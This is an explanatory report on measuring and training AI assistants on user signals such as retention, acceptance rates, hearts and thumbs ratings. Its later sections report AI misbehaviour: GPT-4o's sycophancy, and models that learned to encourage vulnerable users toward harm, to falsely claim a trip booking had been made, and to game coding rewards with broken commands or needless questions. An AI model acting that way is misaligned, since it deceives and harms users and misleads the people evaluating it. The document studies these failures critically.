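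People use an assistant less after it gives them an unhelpful response. Apple researchers measured this in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, by Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023). They took one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users in August 2021, and reviewers judged about 80% of the assistant's responses helpful. The researchers then compared how soon people used the assistant again after helpful and unhelpful responses, adjusting for the type of request, the device and each person's previous activity.

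People were less likely to have returned after an unhelpful response. The difference was largest at around 24 hours, when it reached 3.2 percentage points. It was consistently significant between 8 and 65 hours and had faded after about a week. People who got unhelpful responses may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, but the pattern is plausible, and it means a large A/B test can detect a change in quality from usage alone.

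The effect is small, however, and Meta's classifier uses a six-hour period, which ends before the time when Xiu and colleagues found a reliable difference. Chatbots may differ from the voice assistants of 2021, but the result is a reason to measure returns over a few days.

Usage can also make an assistant look better than it is, because dissatisfied users leave. Xiu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. In a survey of active users, 68% would then report being satisfied. The error would be less than 1 point if the gap in returns were only the 3.2 points they measured after a single bad response, but it becomes serious when repeated failures drive people away.

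In a second sample, of 5,000 users over six months, new users started with more unusual requests than existing users made, but gradually came to phrase them much as existing users did. Those who soon stopped using the assistant had made the most unusual requests, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests as on ordinary ones. Its success rate could therefore rise without any improvement in the software, because people gave up on tasks it couldn't do. A company that evaluates a new model only on requests from current users may miss the tasks that former users most wanted help with.

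*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) related usage of Ash, a mental health chatbot, to how people said they were doing. The study followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. People were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home on slightly more days. The researchers checked for inflated self-regard, a possible effect of flattering chatbots, and found no change.

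The study had no comparison group, and people often seek help when they feel unusually bad, so many would have improved anyway. People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes improved slightly more. Using it for ten extra days was associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction. After accounting for people's starting scores, each of these usage measures explained only 0.6% to 1.2% of the remaining variation in later well-being. The number of messages didn't significantly predict any measure of well-being.

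This is weak evidence that regular use of Ash benefits people. People who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep using it regularly. The sample was also more engaged than typical Ash users, because people had to complete a survey in the app after four weeks. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

The study does show that the choice of usage measure matters. A company that counted messages would have found no clear link with well-being, while one that counted days would have found a small one. The count of minutes is also doubtful. The average session lasted about 69 minutes but contained only 24 user messages, so the app was probably often open while nobody was using it.

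### Holdouts and choices after a trial

A company can test whether an assistant is better than no assistant by withholding it from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout. If the assistant is on by default for everyone else, comparing the two groups gives its average effect on all the people who received it, including those who ignore it. That is the right average for deciding whether to give the assistant to everyone, though it can combine a large gain for some people with a small loss for many others.

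A holdout can be easier to justify when a tool is in short supply. In Dillon and colleagues' Copilot trial, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, so most employees had to go without anyway. Firms agreed to assign at least 50 licences at random. The time people spent on email fell in the first month and stayed lower throughout the trial, so the effect wasn't just a brief response to something new.

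Holdouts are rarely perfect. Some people in the comparison group got Copilot licences anyway, and both groups could use other tools such as ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had. Only about 12% of the median participant's close colleagues had Copilot. A whole team with Copilot might save more time if it reorganised its meetings, or less if everyone started sending longer emails. To test this, a company would have to assign Copilot to entire teams at random.

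A company could also let people try both arrangements before they choose. It could give a random sample of users a month with the assistant and a month without it, in random order, and then require them to choose whether to keep it. The random order would show whether people pick whatever they had last. The company should also record how long their work takes in each month, because people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. Allcott and colleagues used a similar design when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks and then made them choose a search engine.

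### Randomising the default

A company can also randomly assign the default, turning a feature on for one group and off for another, while letting both groups change the setting. This design was used in the two-default model to estimate what people want, and it can also show what they gain from the feature.

Suppose that 20% of people use a feature when it is off by default and 70% when it is on by default. The group with the feature on by default saves an average of 3 more minutes a week than the other group, counting both users and non-users. The table divides people by how they respond to the default.

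| People | Share | Use the feature when it is off by default | Use the feature when it is on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it under either default | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Use it only when it is on by default | 50% | No | Yes |
| Never use it | 30% | No | No |

The default doesn't change whether people in the first and last rows use the feature. If it affects people only by changing whether they use it, the whole difference comes from the 50% in the middle row. In a group of 100 people, the total saving is 300 minutes, and 50 people account for it, so each of them saves an average of 6 minutes:

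3 / (0.70 − 0.20) = 6

This average describes only the people who use the feature because it is on by default. The 20% who would turn it on themselves may gain much more, and the 30% who never use it might gain nothing if they did. A third group without access to the feature would make it possible to estimate the gain for the 20%. If people in the off-by-default group saved an average of 2.4 minutes more than people without access, the 20% who turned the feature on would save an average of 2.4/0.2 = 12 minutes each, twice as much as the people who use it only because of the default.

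*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) used a three-group design like this to study electricity pricing. Between 2011 and 2013, a utility in Sacramento, California, offered some households a plan with higher prices at times of peak demand. It put a second group on the plan by default but let them opt out, and it kept a control group on ordinary prices. About 20% of those offered the plan joined, and more than 90% of those put on it by default stayed. The people who had the plan only because of the default still cut their peak use, by about half as much as those who had signed up.

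Participation was therefore more than four times as high under the opt-out default, but the effect on electricity use grew by much less. In an online appendix to an earlier version, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2017) report that the default roughly doubled the average reduction for one of the two pricing plans. Retention wouldn't have revealed this difference in response, because customers who were on a plan by default left no sooner than those who had chosen it.

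*Long-Term Effects of Time-of-Day Pricing Experiments* (NBER, 2017) reports that customers who had signed up cut their peak electricity use by more than 25% at first, compared with about 10% for customers enrolled by default. The reduction then grew among the default customers and shrank among the others. A one-week test of an AI feature people didn't ask for could similarly miss what they learn about it over time. Lower electricity use isn't a benefit in itself, since a household may have to put up with a hotter home, but bills also fell slightly in both groups.

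### When the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the default affects people only by changing whether they use the feature. This assumption can easily be false for an AI feature. Suppose that when the feature is on by default, the 30% who never use it each lose a minute a week dismissing its pop-ups. The people who use it only because it is on by default must then save 6.6 minutes each, not 6, for the average to be 3.

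The error can also go the other way. If the 20% who use the feature under either default use it more when it is always visible and save an extra 5 minutes each, they account for 1 of the 3 minutes. The people who use the feature because of the default then save only 4 minutes each.

Fowlie and colleagues looked for a similar problem by comparing the control group with households that hadn't joined a plan. In one case, households that were invited but didn't join used slightly less electricity than the control group. The invitation may have made them think about their energy use, or they may have been different to begin with. A software company could check whether people who don't use a feature work more slowly when it is on by default, but that comparison would have the same weakness.

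The calculation also requires that the default never discourages anyone from using the feature, and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else. The second condition often fails at work. For example, an assistant may save the sender of an email five minutes but make the email take longer for the recipient to read.

Finally, the default has to change enough people's use of the feature. If it changes use for half of them, and the average saving of 3 minutes could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the gain for those people could be anywhere from 2 to 10 minutes. If the default raised use only from 65% to 70%, an error of one minute in the average would become an error of 20 minutes in the estimated gain. The method is therefore most useful where defaults are strong, which is also where ordinary usage figures are least informative. It can't be used for a feature people can't turn off, although a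 holdout would still work.

### Whether people keep what the assistant produces

Many companies can't run a holdout for every change, so they need signals that track benefit more closely than visits or messages do. One is what people do with an assistant's output. Someone who keeps a suggested paragraph presumably found it more useful than someone who deletes it.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to classify how people treated the output of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in 249,834 conversations. Most often, people adapted the output substantially, doing so in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks and 60% of those about consequential ones. They used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes. They rejected it in 1% to 2% of conversations.

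The low rejection rate is encouraging, but it probably misses many people who closed the window and wrote something themselves. Shao and colleagues also couldn't see edits that people made after the conversation, and they suggest that unchanged use is even rarer than it appears. The AI's classifications may also be inaccurate. For each category scheme, the researchers compared the AI's labels with their own on ten conversations, found 56% agreement, and revised the instructions until the labels matched. A fair test of accuracy would need conversations that weren't used to revise the instructions.

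Editing rates are hard to interpret. Someone who rewrites half of a draft may have saved an hour or may have wasted time fixing a bad start. People also edit more when the task matters more, so a better model could have a higher editing rate because people trust it with harder work. Conversation length has the same problem, since it rose from an average of 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for the highest-stakes ones.

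Acceptance rates also depend on the design of the software. Most commercial AI writing tools let people accept a batch of suggestions at once by default, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026). In its experiment, some students could accept or reject eight suggestions together. Others had to decide on each one separately, and some of those also had to explain every decision. With a batch button, one click can count as eight acceptances, even if the student read only the first suggestion. Acceptance rates from two tools are therefore comparable only if people accept suggestions in the same way.

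Acceptance rates can also understate how useful an assistant is. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people followed AI advice less often when they knew that a researcher would review their use of it. They also got fewer answers right, although their pay depended only on their answers. Employees might likewise reject good suggestions if they think that relying on AI makes them look less capable. The experiment also didn't count advice as followed when it matched a person's first answer. An acceptance rate measured this way leaves out confirmation, which can be valuable to someone who was unsure.

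A better measure would combine how much of the output remains a week later, whether anyone found mistakes in it, and how long the person spent on the task. A company could also run occasional holdouts that measure time and errors, then check which everyday signals best predict the results. It could adapt Meta's method for predicting engagement to predict measured benefit instead.

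## Training models on usage signals

A company can also train a model on the signals it uses to evaluate models, and a poor signal then does more damage. In an A/B test, a poor signal may lead the company to pick the worse of two versions, whereas training changes the model over thousands of small steps in whatever direction raises the signal.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from paid annotators, from automatic checks or from what users do.

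### How user behaviour becomes a reward

Users can't rate every response a model writes in training, so companies often train another model to predict how they would react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this for its Meta AI chatbot:

- The researchers chose a signal, the "Love" heart that people can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI one to two weeks later.
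- They collected a million logged replies and labelled each one 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so they included extra examples until hearts made up 10% of the data.
- They trained a small language model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.
- In reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the software updated it towards the one with the highest score. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.

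Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests. But the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a high score meant that people would probably like a reply, whether or not it was true.

Some developers leave out the predictor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plugin that sends each acceptance or rejection directly back to the model as a reward. Others use a predictor without changing the chatbot. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had a chatbot write four replies and showed the user the one with the highest predicted engagement. Their company, Chai, offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters.

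### Where defaults affect the data

Most people don't react to most responses, so the company has to decide what silence means. The table shows four rules from these systems.

| Signal | Counts as approval | Counts as disapproval | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts (Han and colleagues) | Adding a heart | Not adding one | Disapproval |
| Code suggestions (RLinf) | Pressing Tab | Not pressing Tab within 10 seconds, or typing something else | Disapproval |
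| Continuing (Irvine and colleagues) | Sending another message | Ending the conversation | Disapproval |
| Regenerating (Irvine and colleagues) | Keeping the reply | Asking for a new one | Approval |

Each rule mislabels some people. A programmer who studies a suggestion for 12 seconds before accepting it may count as having rejected it. Under the last rule, someone who gives up on a Chai chatbot and closes the app counts as having approved the final reply.

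Suppose a company switches an assistant on for everyone, and many of the new users ignore it. They add thousands of zeros to the data under the heart rule and thousands of approvals under the regenerating rule, even though their opinion of the assistant is the same in both cases. The zeros may do little harm if these people ignore every kind of reply equally, because the predictor can still learn which replies get more hearts than others. But it learns the tastes of people who give hearts, and Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI.

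The default also determines which responses people see. If an assistant gives long answers unless someone asks for short ones, nearly all the feedback will be about long answers, including feedback from people who would have preferred short ones. Companies can learn how people react to something new only by showing it to them. For this reason, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, releases each new version of its suggestion model to users. Collecting the data for the next training step then takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

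*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for both unclear silence and uneven exposure. It sorts logged responses into hidden groups to model how the feedback arose, then trains the predictor to approximate the result of training on complete feedback. This could help when silence is ambiguous. But the method treats any positive signal, such as copying a response, as real approval, so it can't correct a rule that counts doing nothing as a positive signal.

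Many AI tools collect usage data by default, and their makers use it to try to improve them, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) by the digital rights group EFF. People who opt out probably include many of those most wary of AI, so their complaints are missing from the training data. Opt-in data could easily be less representative, though, because it would include only people who cared enough to volunteer. Sharing by default probably gives a company a more accurate picture of its users, but it doesn't show that they agreed to share their data.

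### When leaving a feature on counts as approval

Suppose 1,000 people use a text editor with an AI assistant that is on by default. To learn how often the assistant should offer help, the company counts each appearance as approved unless the person responds by switching the assistant off.

A quiet version appears once a month for each person. Ten people dislike it and all ten switch it off. An intrusive version appears 20 times a month. It annoys 600 people, but only 60 of them find the switch, each after ten appearances.

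| | Quiet version | Intrusive version |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances in a month | 1,000 | 19,400 |
| People who switch it off | 10 | 60 |
| Appearances that count as approved | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| People who dislike it | 10 | 600 |

The intrusive version gets the higher score because every ignored interruption counts in its favour. A model trained to raise this score would learn to interrupt more. If the company counted each person once, at the end of the month, the quiet version would score 99% and the intrusive version 94%. That puts the versions in the right order but still counts 540 annoyed people as satisfied. Requiring everyone to choose whether to keep the assistant would give 99% for the quiet version and 40% for the intrusive one.

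People may also approve of something that doesn't help them. Someone who hopes that a rash is harmless may give a thumbs-up to a reply that wrongly says it is. Changing the default, or requiring an active choice, would not change that rating, because the person had already read and judged the reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure of training on user feedback involved users approving of bad responses. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

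OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

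Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who had it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

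By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
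- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to testers' impressions
- let some volunteers try certain updates before release
- explain the known limitations of each update.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let people choose from several default personalities.

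The episode is not evidence of a default effect. People had to press a button to give a thumbs-up, and both groups in the A/B test had ChatGPT under the same default. Most users did receive the update without choosing it, but the approval that misled OpenAI came from actions people took.

It also isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward. Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about language model training, suggests in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI probably trained a model to predict thumbs ratings and that this reward was too easy to exploit. He thinks people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

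Lambert also suggests that the update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have measured the average effect correctly and still missed serious harm in some conversations. User feedback also helped OpenAI find the problem within days of launch, so the episode is a better argument against relying on feedback alone than against collecting it.

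### Experiments on training for engagement

Chai's 2023 experiments are an early demonstration that selecting replies for engagement increases it. Irvine and colleagues gave new users either an ordinary chatbot or one whose replies a reward model had selected. Choosing replies that people were likely to answer made conversations 24% longer and raised the share of users who came back on day 30 by 12%. Choosing replies that people were unlikely to regenerate made conversations only 4% longer but raised day-30 retention by 25%. Combining the two raised retention by 30%, though the difference from 25% might be due to chance.

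Conversation length was thus a poor guide even to retention. When people return after a month to a chatbot they use for fun, that is some evidence that they enjoyed it, but Chai didn't measure whether they were glad they had spent the time.

Han and colleagues tested what else changes when a chatbot is trained to get more heart reactions from users. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight placed on predicted heart reactions and gave each to a random group of Meta AI users.

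| Weight on hearts | Hearts per reply | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and it came with a drop in helpfulness, as scored by a model that imitates Meta's annotators. People often add a heart to the last message of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on user signals doesn't always produce a chatbot that tries to keep people talking, because the result depends on when people give the signal.

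The harm may fall on only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

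In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to claim falsely that it had made the booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected little or no change in the trained models, and they detected none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a good average rating can hide serious harm. If a model changes its behaviour towards only 2 users in 100, the other 98 will give much the same ratings as before, and the 2 may give better ones. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed the settings to make such behaviour likely.

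Meta has since described a longer effort to train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people engaged and 19.4% in how much each engaged user did.

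The researchers trained models to predict user signals, such as whether a person gives a thumbs-up or replies within ten minutes, but decided that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards. When the chatbot asked a useful question, people often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer instead of the question, so the predictor scored long answers higher than questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

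The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences, and user signals only helped choose examples for another stage of training. Engagement was still the underlying goal, because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Some overfitting also remained. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but engaged users did 2.9% less with it in the A/B test. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

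### Coding tools trained on accepted suggestions

Training on user behaviour is probably easiest to justify when the signal is an accepted code suggestion. A programmer sees a specific suggestion, presses a key to accept it and often finds out within minutes whether it works, so a bad code suggestion is easier to detect than bad advice about a relationship.

Cursor trains the model behind its Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, on acceptances and rejections. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, the training teaches it to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above a target. A simple reward could do this by giving 3 points for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

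3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is above zero only when p is more than 25%, so the model does better to stay silent when its confidence is below that. The reward for the intrusive assistant in the earlier example did not discourage interruptions in this way, because it counted every ignored interruption as a success.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers did the same amount of coding, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Having fewer to dismiss is a plausible benefit even if it didn't make anyone much faster.

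A higher acceptance rate is not always an improvement. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested a filter that hides suggestions programmers are unlikely to accept. The filter raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but lowered the share of code the tool completed. Programmers may prefer fewer, better suggestions, but some of the hidden ones would have saved them typing.

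GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing on acceptance rates for its Copilot coding assistant could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company also began to optimise for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep, and it reports a 20% rise in that measure. However, programmers can also keep code with a mistake they haven't noticed.

Cursor converts user interactions into rewards for training Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, and can produce a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit the rewards, which were no harder to game than an artificial test even though they came from real users. It sometimes produced broken commands to avoid a penalty, or put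 off an edit by asking an unnecessary question.

GitHub has moved away from using acceptance as the reward. It says it trained its next-edit suggestion model with a grader that judges the quality of each edit. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that a newer model also learns from an AI grader, while Microsoft uses acceptances, dismissals and retained characters to compare versions in A/B tests. The developers start from the principle that users may not want even a correct edit, so the best response is sometimes no edit.

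In one comparison, Microsoft kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing suggestions again after programmers had ignored them. Dismissals per user fell by 22%. Dismissals fell by 10% with a new model and changes to the editor, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A training system that treated every dismissal as a judgement of the model would have penalized the model for dismissals caused by the editor.

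### When A/B tests select for retention

A company that never trains its models directly on user behaviour could still make them better at retaining people than at helping them. If it tests many changes and keeps only those that raise retention, the process resembles evolution, and nobody has to intend the result. For example, a change meant to improve a model's writing might also make the model more agreeable, and the company would keep the change because people came back more often.

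A model can retain users by helping them better, but this is often hard. It could also agree with their mistakes, end complete answers with questions, avoid admitting when it doesn't know something, or fail to mention that a rival offers a feature for free. Any of these might bring people back without making them better off.

The pressure from A/B testing is much weaker than that from reinforcement learning. A test that ends in a decision to keep or drop a change provides at most one bit of information, while reinforcement learning scores a huge number of responses, so A/B testing alone has probably not shaped models very much. The pressure grows as companies test more changes, and methods like Meta's for predicting engagement let them screen many more versions than they could test on users.

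Companies state different aims. Nie and colleagues write that their character models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics", and Chai says much the same. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules and whether users like the answers. Lambert reported in 2025 that people who trained model behaviour at leading laboratories told him they were not thinking about retention at all and were mostly trying to make models appropriately willing to discuss sensitive subjects. He considers the GPT-4o update a training and evaluation error, though some well-respected people he knows in AI thought it was deliberate.

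Lambert's account is good evidence about the intentions of the people he spoke to, but the argument about A/B tests depends on which measures are used to decide whether a change reaches users, whatever the intentions. OpenAI looked at usage patterns as well as ratings in its A/B tests, but hasn't said how much weight it gave each. Selection for retention is a stated aim for social chatbots, but for general assistants it is a reasonable worry with little direct evidence behind it.

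### How to make the signals better

Companies could ask for ratings later, when people have had time to discover mistakes. But fewer people answer a late survey, and some never find out they got bad advice. It is also hard to tell which of many replies led to a rating given a week later.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 aspects of how users of the mental health chatbot Ash behave, from voicing an insight to returning days later. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose between replies in simulated conversations. Predictions of whether a user would return barely differed between replies. Choosing replies by these predictions alone raised retention, as estimated by a separate model, less than half as much as choosing them by a mixture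 of 26 signals.

Rewarding only users' agreement with the chatbot achieved 95% of the 26-signal mixture's gain in predicted retention. Predicted retention therefore barely distinguished a chatbot that users merely agreed with from one that also encouraged insight and avoided complaints. Rewarding longer user messages made the simulated users more distressed, because it encouraged them to dwell on their problems. Only the 26-signal mixture increased positive feelings and appreciation without significantly changing distress or negative feelings.

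In an A/B test with real users, a model trained on the mixture of signals improved retention and signs of progress in the conversations. Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes Ash, didn't measure symptoms in this test because too few people complete the surveys. The result is encouraging for combining signals, but it doesn't show that users' mental health improved.

The same mixture worked less well when the researchers trained a model on it with full reinforcement learning. In simulation, the model's replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and users voiced fewer insights. A reward that works well for choosing between ordinary replies can still fail when a model is free to find new ways to raise it.

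Checking outcomes addresses mistaken approval more directly. A company can run the code, confirm that a booking exists or compare an answer with a reliable source. Many conversations have no easily checked outcome, so companies use AI graders, which also make mistakes. Williams and colleagues used another model as a grader to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip instead, which the grader often missed.

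Default bias is easier to reduce. A company can give silence little or no weight, count each person once instead of counting every appearance, and sometimes ask a random sample of users to choose whether to keep a feature. It can also correct for differences in response rates. Suppose 20 of 100 users are keen and 80 are indifferent, and half of the keen users but only a tenth of the others answer a survey. The company gets 10 answers from keen users and 8 from the rest, so keen users supply 56% of the answers. Counting each keen user's answer twice and each of the others ten times restores the true proportions of 20 and 80.

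This works only if the company can identify the two groups and the people who answer resemble the silent people in their own group. Giving silence less weight discards useful data, such as long use by people who could easily have left, and makes the company rely more on people who enjoy rating things.

Another option, suggested by Han and colleagues, is to reward a reply for the hearts users are predicted to give it only if it also scores well for helpfulness. In their experiment, they added the two goals together, so a gain in hearts could make up for a loss of helpfulness. Requiring a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, as long as the score is reliable.

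Companies could also disclose what they train for. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve people's well-being, proposes that providers who market a well-being mode state whether each mode optimises for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. The paper acknowledges the opposing view that training on ordinary preferences produces assistants most people find useful, while one that aims at their long-term good could seem intrusive or preachy. It therefore suggests keeping the usual mode as the default and offering the well-being mode as an alternative. This would avoid imposing the well-being mode on people who don't want it, but many who would benefit might never turn it on.
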